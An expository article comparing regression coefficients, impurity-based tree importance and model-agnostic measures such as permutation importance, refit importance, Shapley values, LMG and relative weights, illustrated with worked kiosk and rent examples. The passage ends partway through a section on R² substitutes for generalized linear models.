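# Biases of Regression Coefficients and Impurity-Based Feature Importance, Compared with Model-Agnostic Measures

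## What feature importance measures, and the two kinds of score

A feature-importance score is a number that measures how much one input matters to a predictive model. Machine-learning researchers call these inputs features, and statisticians working with regressions call them predictors. A hospital that forecasts which patients will return may want to know whether age or blood pressure matters more to its model. A biologist with measurements of five thousand genes may want a short list to study. Both will usually score every feature and sort the features by score.

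Analysts can get an importance score in two broad ways. They can read it off the model's internals, such as the coefficients of a regression or the gains recorded while a decision tree grew. Or they can use only the model's predictions and check how these, or their errors, change when a feature's information is removed. Many projects use a different score for each type of model. Attolico (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, forecast Singapore's economic growth from about seventy variables and ranked them by coefficients in the penalized linear models, by impurity decreases in the random forest, and by a derivative-based score in the neural networks. Whether such rankings are comparable depends on what each score measures, but practitioners seldom start by asking what that is. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, cite a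 study in which people from industry and science chose explanation methods mostly by publication year, or by whether the output matched what they already believed.

### Regressions, trees and forests

A linear regression predicts the outcome as a weighted sum of the predictors,

$$\hat{y} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_p x_p .$$

Least squares chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimize the sum of squared errors, $\sum (y - \hat{y})^2$, over the training rows. Because the errors are squared, one miss of 10 adds as much to the sum as a hundred misses of 1. The problem has an exact solution, which is unique unless some predictor is a perfect linear combination of the others. Each coefficient is the change in the prediction when its predictor rises by one unit and the others stay fixed.

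A decision tree sorts rows into groups by conditions such as "temperature above 20 degrees". The algorithm starts with all training rows in one node and tries every feature and threshold that would divide them. For each split, it calculates the reduction in impurity, a measure of how mixed the outcomes in a node are (the Gini index or entropy for classes, the variance for numbers). For example, four days with sales of 10, 12, 30 and 32 have a variance of 101. Separating the first two days from the last two leaves a variance of 1 in each group, a reduction of 100. The algorithm keeps the best split and repeats the search inside each new node until the nodes are pure or too small to divide. A new row then follows the conditions to a final node, and the tree predicts that node's majority class or average. The usual internal score for trees, the mean decrease in impurity (MDI), adds up the reductions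 from each feature's splits.

Single trees are unstable, because changing a few training rows can produce a quite different tree. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) combined many trees and added randomness in two places. Each tree trains on its own sample, drawn with replacement from the original rows, so some rows appear several times and about a third do not appear at all. At each node, the algorithm searches only a small random group of features for the best split, which keeps the trees from all making the same mistakes. The forest predicts categories by majority vote and numbers by averaging. On a diabetes data set with 768 rows and 8 variables, the individual trees misclassified about 33.1% of cases and the forest 24.2%. The rows missing from a tree's sample are its out-of-bag data. Predicting each row using only the trees that did not train on it gives an estimate of the forest's error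 on unseen data without a separate test set.

### Three things a score can measure

For example, the owner of a summer ice-cream kiosk might use three features to predict how many cones he will sell in a day: the reading on his wall thermometer, the temperature in a weather app, and whether the schools are on holiday. Sales rise by 10 cones for each standard deviation increase in the thermometer reading. Half of the days are holidays, which bring 5 cones more than average, and the other half bring 5 fewer. The app shows the thermometer's reading plus random error whose variance is a tenth of the thermometer's. Temperature and holidays are unrelated. The person who built the owner's forecasting model trusted the app and fixed the thermometer's weight at zero. Least squares then gives the app a weight of 9.1 and the holidays a weight of 5.

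Which feature matters most? The arithmetic gives three answers, all in units of mean squared error.

| Feature | Error removed by the feature on its own | Error added when the best predictor loses the feature | Error added when the owner's model gets scrambled values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | 100 | 9 | 0 |
| Weather app | 91 | 0 | 182 |
| School holiday | 25 | 25 | 50 |

Each feature ranks first in one column. The left-hand column reflects marginal association, the dependence between a feature and the outcome when the other features are ignored. The middle column reflects conditional association, the dependence that remains once the other features are known. The app has no conditional association with the outcome because its readings add no information once the thermometer's are known. The right-hand column describes what one fitted model relies on. The app's figure there is twice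 its 91 in the left-hand column because the model still gives scrambled readings full weight, which does more harm than having no readings.

A score that ranks the thermometer last is therefore accurate as a description of the owner's model but badly wrong as a measure of marginal association. A score is biased when it departs systematically from the quantity it should measure, so calling it biased is meaningless without specifying that quantity. Much of the argument over whether a given score is biased comes from people having different quantities in mind.

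A feature can also have conditional association with the outcome but no marginal association. Ewald and colleagues give the example of two fair coins and an outcome that is 1 when the coins differ. Each coin has zero marginal association with the outcome because it gives no information on its own, but the largest possible conditional association because it determines the outcome once the other coin is known. No single score can measure both kinds of association, and Ewald and colleagues point out that a doctor may reasonably care about either. The doctor might ask which blood markers are associated with a disease, which is a marginal question, or whether the lab can drop one of the tests without losing accuracy, which is a conditional one.

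The same split appears in real data. In the diabetes data, Breiman found that scrambling variable 2 increased the forest's error most, followed by variable 8 and then variable 6. A forest that used variable 2 alone had an error of 29.7%. Adding variable 8 reduced the error only to 29.4%, while adding variable 6 reduced it to 26.4%. Variable 8 carries some of the same information as variable 2, so a forest trained on all the variables uses both, even though variable 8 adds little once variable 2 is included.

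Other targets include causal effect. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define each notion of importance by the condition under which a feature has none: a feature is causally null if setting it to a different value would leave the distribution of the outcome unchanged. The kiosk's thermometer is causally null because heating it would not change ice cream sales, even though it ranks first in the left-hand column. None of the scores discussed here measures causal effects without further assumptions about how the data arose. Raskutti and colleagues also argue that researchers should not benchmark two methods against each other unless both are known to target the same notion. Many published comparisons of importance scores would have difficulty meeting this condition.

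### Permutation, refitting and Shapley values

The right-hand column of the table is permutation importance. The analyst takes a trained model and a set of rows, preferably rows that the model did not train on, and records the average error. Then he shuffles one feature's values across the rows, leaves everything else in place, and records the error again. With $L$ for the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction), $f$ for the model, $X_{-j}$ for all features except feature $j$, and $\tilde{X}_j$ for the shuffled feature,

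$$\text{PI}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(\tilde{X}_j, X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big].$$

Shuffling is random, so it is best to repeat it and average the results. Breiman introduced this measure for random forests, shuffling the feature within each tree's out-of-bag rows. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) extended it to any fixed model under the name "model reliance", using the ratio of the two errors instead of the difference in the formula above. A ratio of 2 means that shuffling the feature doubles the loss, and a ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on it.

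Refit importance removes the feature before training. The analyst trains the model once with all features and once without feature $j$, and compares the errors:

$$\text{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big].$$

Here $f_{-j}$ is the model trained without the feature, and LOCO stands for "leave one covariate out". LOCO requires one extra round of training per feature, whereas permutation needs only extra predictions. The two also measure different things. Fisher and colleagues observe that comparing two models does not show how much either relies on the feature. They call the result "algorithm reliance" because the models share a training algorithm. In the kiosk example, the score changes with the training procedure even though the data stay the same. If least squares may use all three features, dropping the app does not raise the error, because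 the thermometer replaces it. If the thermometer's weight must be zero, dropping the app raises the error by 91.

In *xplainfi*, a software package for computing importance scores, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things an analyst may want to study: one fitted model, a learning algorithm, and the process that generated the data. Conclusions about the data require a model close to the best possible predictor, which in practice means using a strong learner and tuning it extensively.

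The choice of score can change how features rank. Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest on a standard data set of bicycle rentals, with 731 days and 12 features, and computed both permutation and refit importance. The forest explained 90% of the variance on test data. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records were among the top six features under both scores, but in different orders. The orders differed because the two formulas measure different things, not because of an error in the computation.

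Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain them with a company whose profit $v(S)$ depends on the set $S$ of employees who come to work. An employee's contribution is the profit with her minus the profit without her, but this depends on who else is there. The Shapley value averages it over every order in which the staff could arrive. For $d$ employees, or features, numbered 1 to $d$,

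$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. In the kiosk example, let $v(S)$ be the error that the best predictor removes when it has the features in $S$. The thermometer removes 100 if it comes before the app and 9 if it comes after, which averages to about 54.5. The app removes 91 if it comes before the thermometer and nothing otherwise, which averages to 45.5. The holidays remove 25 in any order. The three values add up to 125, which is all the error that the features can remove. The ranking is the same as for marginal association, but the two temperature readings now share credit that each would get almost in full without the other.

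*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which applies the formula to a single prediction. Here $v(S)$ is the model's average prediction when the features in $S$ keep their values from the row being explained and the others vary. Suppose the app reads one unit above average on a holiday. The owner's model predicts 14.1 cones more than usual, and SHAP assigns 9.1 of them to the app, 5 to the holiday and none to the thermometer, provided the values of the varying features are drawn from the whole dataset. An analyst can instead draw them only from days that resemble the one being explained, and the scores may then differ. Chen and colleagues call the two versions marginal and conditional Shapley values.

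Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy three requirements together. The scores plus the baseline must add up to the prediction, an absent feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every combination of other features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the proof leaves open how to choose $v$, which also affects the scores.

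SHAP scores are local, meaning that each explains the prediction for one row. Coefficients, MDI and permutation importance are global and describe the model as a whole. Averaging the absolute SHAP values over all rows turns them into a global score. If the app's readings follow a normal distribution, this gives about 7.6 cones for the app and 5 for the holidays. The calculation does not use actual sales, so a model that predicts badly can still have large SHAP values. The average also hides rare cases. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) used the row-by-row scores of a mortality model to find risk factors that strongly affect a few people, which a ranking by average would place low.

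### Model-specific and model-agnostic scores

A model-specific score is computed from the internals of one type of model. A random forest has no regression coefficients and a regression has no splits, so neither coefficients nor MDI can be computed for both. Permutation importance, refit importance and Shapley values are model-agnostic because they are defined using only predictions or errors. Refit importance also requires access to the training procedure, which an outsider studying a commercial model will not have. An analyst can use the same model-agnostic score to compare a regression with a forest, but that score may not measure what the analyst wants, and permutation importance has distortions of its own.

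A measure is model-agnostic if its definition applies to any model, even if the algorithm that computes it works for only one type. Computing exact Shapley values generally requires evaluating every subset of features, and 30 features have more than a billion subsets. General-purpose methods therefore sample the subsets, which introduces random error. Some types of model allow shortcuts. In a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of feature $j$ is $\beta_j (x_j - \bar{x}_j)$, its coefficient times its distance from the mean. For trees, Lundberg and colleagues devised the algorithm now known as TreeSHAP, which computes exact values in polynomial time. They estimated that sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time for their kidney-disease data, which had 333 features and 10,745 patient visits.

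The two variants of TreeSHAP differ in how far their scores are model-agnostic. The interventional variant fills in missing features from a reference data set and returns exact marginal Shapley values. It runs only on trees, but any other correct method of computing those values would give the same numbers. The path-dependent variant needs no reference data. When it meets a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way. Chen and colleagues class the result as a biased estimate of conditional Shapley values.

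That estimate also depends on how the tree is built. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, constructed two decision trees that give identical predictions for every input. The two trees had the same marginal Shapley values, but for a sizeable part of the data, path-dependent TreeSHAP ranked different features highest in each. According to *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022), the standard software uses the interventional variant by default whenever the user supplies reference data. An analyst who supplies none and gets the path-dependent variant has a score that, like MDI, reflects the tree's structure as well as its predictions.

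## Regression coefficients: units, spread and correlated predictors

A regression coefficient is a change per unit of its predictor, so its size depends on the unit. Suppose a model of monthly rents has a coefficient of −0.05 euros per metre of distance to the nearest station. Recording the distance in kilometres changes the coefficient to −50 euros per kilometre but leaves every prediction the same. In a real example from Gelman (2007), *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, a regression of the logarithm of men's earnings on their height has a slope of 0.024 with height in inches, 0.00096 in millimetres and 1,549 in miles.

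Raw coefficients work well for questions about one predictor, such as how much rents fall with each kilometre. They cannot rank predictors measured in different units, because 50 euros per kilometre cannot be compared with 12 euros per square metre.

### Standardized coefficients

The usual remedy is to multiply each coefficient by its predictor's standard deviation $s_j$ and divide by the outcome's, $s_y$:

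$$\beta_j^* = \beta_j \, \frac{s_j}{s_y}.$$

A standardized coefficient is the change in the predicted outcome, in standard deviations, when the predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed. It doesn't depend on the predictor's units. Switching from metres to kilometres, for example, makes the unstandardized coefficient a thousand times larger and the predictor's standard deviation a thousand times smaller, so the two changes cancel. If the predictors are uncorrelated, the square of each standardized coefficient is the share of the outcome's variance that its predictor explains, and the squares add up to $R^2$, the share that the whole model explains.

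Standardized coefficients can make a predictor look more or less important merely because its values vary more or less in the sample. The University of Virginia Library's *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients* simulates two populations in which an outcome rises by 2 for each unit of a predictor x and by 2 for each unit of a predictor z. The standard deviation of x is 5 in one population and 9 in the other, and the predictors are otherwise the same. The standardized coefficient of x is 0.58 in the first population and 0.79 in the second. Larger samples do not help, because they only make the two misleading estimates more precise. A weaker effect can even have the larger standardized coefficient. If x has a slope of 1 and a standard deviation of 9 in one population, and a slope of 2 and a standard deviation of 4 in another, its standardized coefficients are 0.54 and 0.50,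 respectively.

The distortion also affects predictors that have not changed. Extra spread in x increases the spread of the outcome, which lowers the standardized coefficient of z from 0.81 to 0.61. As a result, z ranks above x in the narrow population but below it in the wide one, although both slopes are 2 in both populations. The University of Notre Dame's *Structural Coefficients in Recursive Models/Evils of Standardization* makes the same point about chains of regressions, where a difference in one variable's variance can make two populations appear to differ in every coefficient.

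Epidemiologists raised this objection early. In *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations*, Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986) rejected both as measures of effect. According to the University of Virginia Library, a 1991 sequel looked at two studies of cholesterol and heart disease. One included only people aged 40 to 59 at the start, while most subjects in the other were between 60 and 75. Cholesterol varies with age, so its standard deviation probably differed between the samples, and standardizing would make the two coefficients less comparable. *Epidemiology* printed the sequel directly after an opposing paper, *In Defense of Standardized Regression Coefficients* (1991).

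Whether a score should reflect a feature's spread depends on what the score is meant to measure. An analyst may want to know how much of the variation in a city's rents is associated with distance from a station. If every flat is 500 metres from one, the answer is none, and a score that ignored the spread would be wrong. But the spread is irrelevant to a tenant who wants to know what living a kilometre closer would cost.

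Standardized coefficients are hard to interpret for predictors with only two values. If half of all flats have a lift, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no, the standard deviation is 0.5, so a change of one standard deviation is half a lift. Gelman recommends leaving such predictors as they are and dividing numeric ones by two standard deviations. The coefficient of a numeric predictor then compares a fairly low value with a fairly high one, much as the lift coefficient compares flats without and with a lift. He applied this to a regression predicting party identification for 989 respondents to a 1992 American election survey. Before rescaling, the coefficient for being African American (−0.98) was twice the size of the one for the parents' party (0.49). Rescaling left the first unchanged and raised the second to 1.66.

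Gelman acknowledges that scaling by two standard deviations still works poorly for rare characteristics. If only one flat in ten has a lift, two standard deviations come to 0.6, well short of the full step from 0 (no lift) to 1 (lift). The ordinary standardized coefficient uses only one standard deviation, so a river view that one flat in a hundred has can score low even if it adds a lot to the rent.

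In the election example, the coefficient of income was −0.43 in the raw regression and 0.41 after rescaling, although the two models make identical predictions. The model includes the product of income and political ideology, so the effect of income depends on ideology. The raw coefficient gives the effect for someone with an ideology of zero, which is outside the scale of 1 to 7. Gelman's procedure also subtracts each variable's mean, so the rescaled coefficient gives the effect for someone of average ideology. In any model with such products, the coefficient of a single term is a poor guide to the variable's importance.

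### Why t-statistics are no substitute

Regression software also prints a t-statistic for each predictor, which is the coefficient divided by its standard error. The t-statistic has no units and doesn't change when the predictor is rescaled, so it can seem suitable for ranking predictors.

There is even an argument for doing so. Bring (1994), in *How to Standardize Regression-Coefficients*, pointed out an inconsistency in the usual definition. A coefficient describes a change in one predictor while the others stay fixed, but the standard deviation describes how much the predictor varies when the others vary too. Flats with the same floor area differ less in their number of rooms than flats in general. The consistent choice is the spread that remains once the other predictors are known, $s_j\sqrt{1-R_j^2}$, where $R_j^2$ is the share of predictor $j$'s variance that the others explain. The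 t-statistic contains exactly this quantity:

$$t_j = \frac{\beta_j \, s_j \sqrt{1-R_j^2}}{s_e}\,\sqrt{n-1}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of rows and $s_e$ is the standard deviation of the model's errors. Both are the same for every predictor, so Bring's corrected coefficients and the t-statistics produce the same ranking, as the University of Houston's *Which variables have the biggest effect?* derives.

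The t-statistic measures how strong the evidence is that a coefficient differs from zero, but it is still a poor measure of importance. Because of the factor $\sqrt{n-1}$, it grows with the sample size even if the relationship stays the same, so with a million rows a trivial effect can have an enormous t-statistic. Differences between t-statistics from different studies therefore mostly reflect differences in sample size.

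Within one regression the ranking does have a meaning, but a narrow one. For a model with $p$ predictors,

$$t_j^2 = (n-p-1)\,\frac{\Delta R_j^2}{1-R^2},$$

where $\Delta R_j^2$ is the fall in $R^2$ when the analyst removes predictor $j$ and fits the model again. Ranking by t-statistics is ranking by this fall, which reflects conditional association. A predictor that another can replace, like the kiosk's weather app, therefore has a small t-statistic however closely it follows the outcome.

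### Two correlated predictors

With two predictors, the effect of correlation is easy to derive. Let the outcome and both predictors have mean 0 and variance 1. Write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the predictors' correlations with the outcome, $r_{12}$ for their correlation with each other, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ for the standardized coefficients. Least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with both predictors, since otherwise a small change in a coefficient would reduce the squared error further. This gives two equations:

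$$r_1 = b_1 + r_{12}\,b_2, \qquad r_2 = r_{12}\,b_1 + b_2 .$$

Each correlation with the outcome is the sum of the predictor's own coefficient and a part that it owes to the other predictor. Substituting $b_2 = r_2 - r_{12}b_1$ into the equation for $r_1$ and solving gives

$$b_1 = \frac{r_1 - r_{12}\,r_2}{1-r_{12}^2},$$

and swapping the subscripts gives $b_2$.

Suppose that in one city, rent has a correlation of 0.5 with floor area and 0.4 with the number of rooms, and that area and rooms have a correlation of 0.8. The standardized coefficient of area is (0.5 − 0.8 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.5, and that of rooms is (0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0. Flats with more rooms cost more only because they tend to be larger. Among flats of equal area, the number of rooms makes no difference to the predicted rent.

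In a suburb, the correlation between rent and rooms is 0.3, and the other two correlations are the same as in the city. The coefficients become 0.72 for area and −0.28 for rooms. The coefficient of rooms is negative even though more rooms still go with higher rents overall. Both numbers are correct. If two flats have the same area, the one with more rooms has smaller rooms, and tenants in the suburb may well pay less for it. The coefficient misleads only readers who take it as a measure of marginal association and conclude that flats with many rooms are cheap.

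The example also shows that a small change in a correlation can change the sign of a coefficient. The coefficient of rooms is positive if the correlation between rooms and rent is above 0.4 and negative if it is below. A small change in one correlation also moved the coefficient of area from 0.5 to 0.72, although area's own correlation with rent did not change. In more extreme cases, a predictor can have a large coefficient and no correlation with the outcome. Such predictors are known as suppressor variables.

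### Variance inflation

Because small changes in the correlations can move the coefficients so far, estimates from limited data are unstable. If the errors have variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of an estimated raw coefficient across repeated samples is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{(n-1)\,s_j^2}\cdot\frac{1}{1-R_j^2}.$$

The fraction on the right is the variance inflation factor (VIF). It equals 1 for a predictor that is uncorrelated with the others and grows without limit as the others come closer to determining it. With two predictors, $R_j^2$ is $r_{12}^2$, so a correlation of 0.8 gives a VIF of 2.8, 0.95 gives 10, and 0.99 gives 50. The standard error grows with the square root of the VIF, so at a correlation of 0.99 it is about seven times as large as it would be with no correlation.

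This happens because few rows are informative. To separate the effect of area from that of rooms, a regression needs flats that break the usual pattern, such as large studios and small flats with many rooms. If nearly every flat follows the pattern, the estimates depend on a few exceptions, and another sample will contain different ones. In a sample of 103 flats from the city, the standard error of each coefficient is about 0.14. The true coefficient of rooms in the city is zero, but about one sample in twenty will give an estimate below −0.29 or above 0.29. An analyst who finds −0.28 in such a sample cannot tell whether the flats came from the city or the suburb.

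The errors in the two coefficients largely cancel when the coefficients are added. A sample that overstates the effect of area usually understates that of rooms, because the model still has to fit the many flats where both are high or both are low. At a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the difference between the two standardized coefficients is nine times the variance of their sum. The data therefore show the combined effect of area and rooms fairly well, but not how to divide it between them.

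Variance inflation makes the coefficient estimates less precise but does not bias them. Over many samples they still average out to the correct values, and a larger sample can make up for the lost precision. Penalties such as ridge and lasso reduce the variance but add some bias.

### Dividing R² among the predictors

Even with unlimited data, the coefficients would not show how much each predictor contributes. In the city, area alone explains 0.25 of the variance in rents, rooms alone explain 0.16, and both together explain 0.25. Area therefore accounts for all the variance that rooms explain, and the analyst has to decide how to divide the shared 0.16 between them. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, observes that most regression models are not specifically suited to questions of importance. For this reason, many statisticians have stopped using coefficients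 to measure importance and instead divide $R^2$ among the predictors.

Grömping's *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (2007) compares the main ways of doing this. These methods give the following scores when applied to the rents.

| Score | City: floor area | City: rooms | Suburb: floor area | Suburb: rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared correlation with rent | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
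| Squared standardized coefficient | 0.25 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Fall in $R^2$ without the predictor | 0.09 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Coefficient times correlation | 0.25 | 0 | 0.36 | −0.08 |
| LMG | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| PMVD | 0.25 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The model explains 0.25 of the variance in the city and 0.28 in the suburb, so any division of the explained variance among the predictors must add up to these totals. Squared correlations add up to too much in both places because they count the shared part twice. The falls in $R^2$ add up to too little because they leave the shared part out. Squared standardized coefficients happen to add up to the correct total in the city, but in the suburb they add up to 0.60, more than twice what the model explains.

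Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, illustrate the problem with two overlapping circles. Each circle represents a predictor, and the overlap represents their shared variance. They state that squared standardized coefficients count the overlap twice. In the city example, however, squared correlations count it twice, while squared standardized coefficients assign all of it to area.

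Multiplying each coefficient by the predictor's correlation with the outcome gives shares that always add up to the explained variance, but some shares can be negative. In the suburb example, rooms receive −0.08, which has no sensible meaning as a share of explained variance. In 1987 the statistician John Pratt set out conditions that justify this method, and they convinced some researchers. Grömping rejects it because of the negative shares.

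LMG is named after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, who proposed it in a 1980 textbook. It is the Shapley value with $R^2$ as the quantity being divided, so a predictor's share is the average amount it adds to $R^2$ over all orders of entry. In the city, if area enters first, it adds 0.25 and rooms then add nothing. If rooms enter first, they add 0.16 and area adds the remaining 0.09. Area therefore averages 0.17 and rooms average 0.08.

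Researchers in several fields discovered the method independently. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban, 2026) recounts that it appeared as averaging over orderings in 1987, hierarchical partitioning in 1991 and dominance analysis in 1993. According to the paper, John Stufken pointed out in 1992 that hierarchical partitioning amounts to the Shapley value. Dominance analysis also examines whether one predictor adds more than another to every subset of the remaining predictors. Its overall score, general dominance, is identical to LMG.

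LMG shares are never negative and always add up to $R^2$, but they don't show the direction of an effect. Rooms get a share of 0.06 in the suburb even though their coefficient there is negative, so an analyst still needs the coefficients. The shares also depend on which other predictors the analyst includes. Suppose the city's data record floor area twice, once from the advertisement and once from the land registry, with identical values. Rooms then get 0.05 and each copy of area gets 0.10, which makes area look much less important than when it was recorded once and got 0.17.

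A categorical heating variable with the values gas, oil and electric enters a regression as two yes-or-no columns, each comparing one type with a baseline type. The coefficients depend on which type is the baseline, so ranking the columns separately makes little sense. Coleman (2022), in *The Importance of Variable Importance*, recommends adding all the columns of such a variable to the model together and giving them one joint share.

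Small samples also distort the shares. On the rows used for fitting, adding a predictor never lowers $R^2$, so even a noise feature gets a small positive share. Analysts often estimate the uncertainty in the shares with the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many samples drawn with replacement from the original rows. According to the manual of the R package relaimpo, Groemping's *Relative Importance of Regressors in Linear Models* (2023), the resulting confidence intervals are suitable only for exploration. In limited simulations, they missed the true value up to twice as often as they should, which would be up to 10% of the time for a 95% interval.

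### Should a predictor with a zero coefficient get credit?

LMG gives rooms a third of the credit in the city, although their coefficient is exactly zero. Barry Feldman considered such a predictor spurious and in 2005 designed another method, the proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD), to give it nothing. Like LMG, it averages the gains in $R^2$ over all orders, but it gives more weight to orders in which the early predictors leave little for the later ones to explain. With two standardized predictors, the order that starts with $x_1$ has weight

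$$\frac{b_1^2}{b_1^2+b_2^2}.$$

In the city, the order that starts with area gets all the weight, so area's share is 0.25 and the share for rooms is 0. In the suburb, that order has a weight of 0.87, and the shares are 0.24 for area and 0.04 for rooms.

Feldman's rule makes sense for prediction, because someone who knows the floor area of a city flat gains nothing from counting its rooms. Grömping accepts this, provided that all the predictors with nonzero coefficients are available. If the advertisements omit the floor area, the number of rooms explains 0.16 of the variance, and an analyst who had dropped it because of its zero share would have nothing left to predict with.

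Grömping thinks the rule is wrong for causal questions, because different causal structures can produce the same regression. Suppose developers first decide how many rooms a flat will have and then make it large enough to hold them. The number of rooms then affects the rent through the floor area, and its coefficient is zero only because the model holds area fixed. Suppose instead that developers start with a given floor area and divide it into as many rooms as fit. The number of rooms then has no influence on the rent. Both stories are consistent with the city's three correlations, so no calculation based on those correlations can determine which is true.

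Grömping describes LMG's even-handedness as a precaution against this uncertainty. In the example, rooms are responsible for 0.16 of the variance if rooms determine area, and for none if area determines rooms. The LMG share of 0.08 is the average of the two and is correct in neither case. Coleman recommends LMG for explanation and PMVD for prediction, which is a reasonable rule of thumb, but an LMG share is a compromise between possible explanations and does not estimate any one of them. Grömping also warns that intervening on a predictor may change its correlations with the others, so even a correct division of the present variance may not predict the intervention's effect.

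The two methods also differ in how much their shares vary from sample to sample. Grömping simulated regressions with four predictors, repeating each setting 500 times. When the predictors were positively correlated, PMVD shares varied distinctly more than LMG shares. PMVD was more stable mainly for predictors with a true coefficient of zero, which it is designed to exclude. Overall, she found LMG preferable in terms of variability. In many applications both methods rank the predictors in the same order, and she suggests computing both and comparing the results. This is harder for American users because the standard version of her software omits PMVD due to a US patent.

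### Relative weights and their bias

LMG is as costly as other exact Shapley values: ten predictors need 1,024 regressions, and each further predictor doubles the number. Relative weights, which the psychologist Jeff Johnson introduced in 2000, avoid this by replacing the predictors with uncorrelated stand-ins. Chang and Chen (2025), in *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation*, describe the calculation in two steps:

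1. Find the set of uncorrelated variables that lies closest to the original predictors. Because the new variables are uncorrelated, the squared correlation of each with the outcome is its share of $R^2$, and nothing overlaps.
2. Pass these shares back to the original predictors. Each predictor receives a fraction of every new variable's share, equal to the squared correlation between the two.

In the city, the stand-in for area explains 0.20 of the variance in rents and the stand-in for rooms explains 0.05. Each has a squared correlation of 0.8 with its own predictor and 0.2 with the other. Area therefore receives 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.17, and rooms receive 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.08. These equal the LMG shares. Chang and Chen note that the two methods always agree for two predictors but generally differ for three or more.

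The justification for relative weights is disputed. In 2014 Roland Thomas and colleagues argued that Johnson's derivation was flawed and that researchers should stop using the method, even though its results are usually close to LMG. Chang and Chen reply that the derivation does not matter if relative weights are treated as a fast approximation of LMG. This is a fair defence, but it leaves relative weights with no meaning of their own, so every ambiguity in the meaning of an LMG share applies to them too.

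Johnson tested how well relative weights approximate LMG by comparing them with an older method by Green, Carroll and DeSarbo (GCD), which uses the same stand-ins but divides their shares among the predictors according to squared regression coefficients. Relative weights were closer to LMG than GCD was in 28 of 31 data sets, and applied researchers largely abandoned GCD. A later comparison, from 2004, used simulated data, but Chang and Chen found that its code could produce impossible correlation matrices and covered only a small part of the possible ones.

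A follow-up paper, *Bias Correction for Relative Importance Measures via Doubly Stochastic Reallocation* (Chang and Chen, 2026), explains what goes wrong with GCD. It holds the predictors fixed and averages each method's shares over all the outcomes that the predictors could explain, weighting those outcomes equally. No predictor deserves an advantage in this setting, and LMG gives each of $p$ predictors an average share of $1/p$. GCD instead favours predictors whose variance inflation factors (VIFs) are high compared with those of the others. In one example with ten predictors, it gave a single predictor an average share of 26%, where 10% would have been fair. If all the predictors are equally correlated with each other, their VIFs are equal and GCD treats them alike, even when strong correlation makes the VIFs high.

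Relative weights do not have this bias, but they make the predictors look more alike than LMG does, which Chang and Chen call levelling. For three predictors with correlations of 0.9, passing the shares back by Johnson's rule preserves 39% of the differences between the stand-ins, compared with 53% for LMG, the benchmark. The GCD rule preserves 68%, so it makes the predictors look more different than LMG does. All three rules give the same ranking, so levelling in this example affects only the apparent gaps between predictors.

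Chang and Chen correct GCD with the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, a standard procedure for balancing tables. The fractions that GCD passes back form a table with a row for each predictor and a column for each stand-in. Every column adds up to 1, so no credit is lost, but the rows of the favoured predictors add up to more than 1. The algorithm rescales the columns and rows in turn until they all add up to 1. Chang and Chen tested the corrected method on 140,000 correlation matrices with three to ten predictors and 100 outcomes each. It came much closer to LMG than the original GCD did. It also beat relative weights when the predictors largely moved together, which is where levelling is worst. Otherwise, relative weights were as good or slightly better.

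The practical value of this is uncertain. With ten predictors or fewer, an analyst can compute LMG exactly in moments, so no approximation is needed. Approximations matter for models with dozens of predictors, where the exact benchmark is impractical to compute and nobody has checked whether the same guidelines hold. Chang and Chen describe their thresholds for choosing a method as empirical. For larger models, an alternative is random sampling, which general-purpose Shapley methods already use.

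### Counts and other outcomes

$R^2$ suits outcomes such as rents, but many outcomes are counts or yes-or-no events. Generalized linear models handle these by modeling a transformed average of the outcome as a weighted sum of predictors, and software offers several substitutes for $R^2$. Acemoglu and colleagues examine which of these substitutes a Shapley division can use. The measure should never fall when a predictor is added. It should be 0 for a model without predictors and 1 for a model that fits every row perfectly. Otherwise, the shares may still rank the predictors, but their sizes are hard to interpret.

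They recommend the Kullback–Leibler $R^2$,

$$R^2_{\mathrm{KL}} = 1 - \frac{D(\text{model})}{D(\text{no predictors})}.$$

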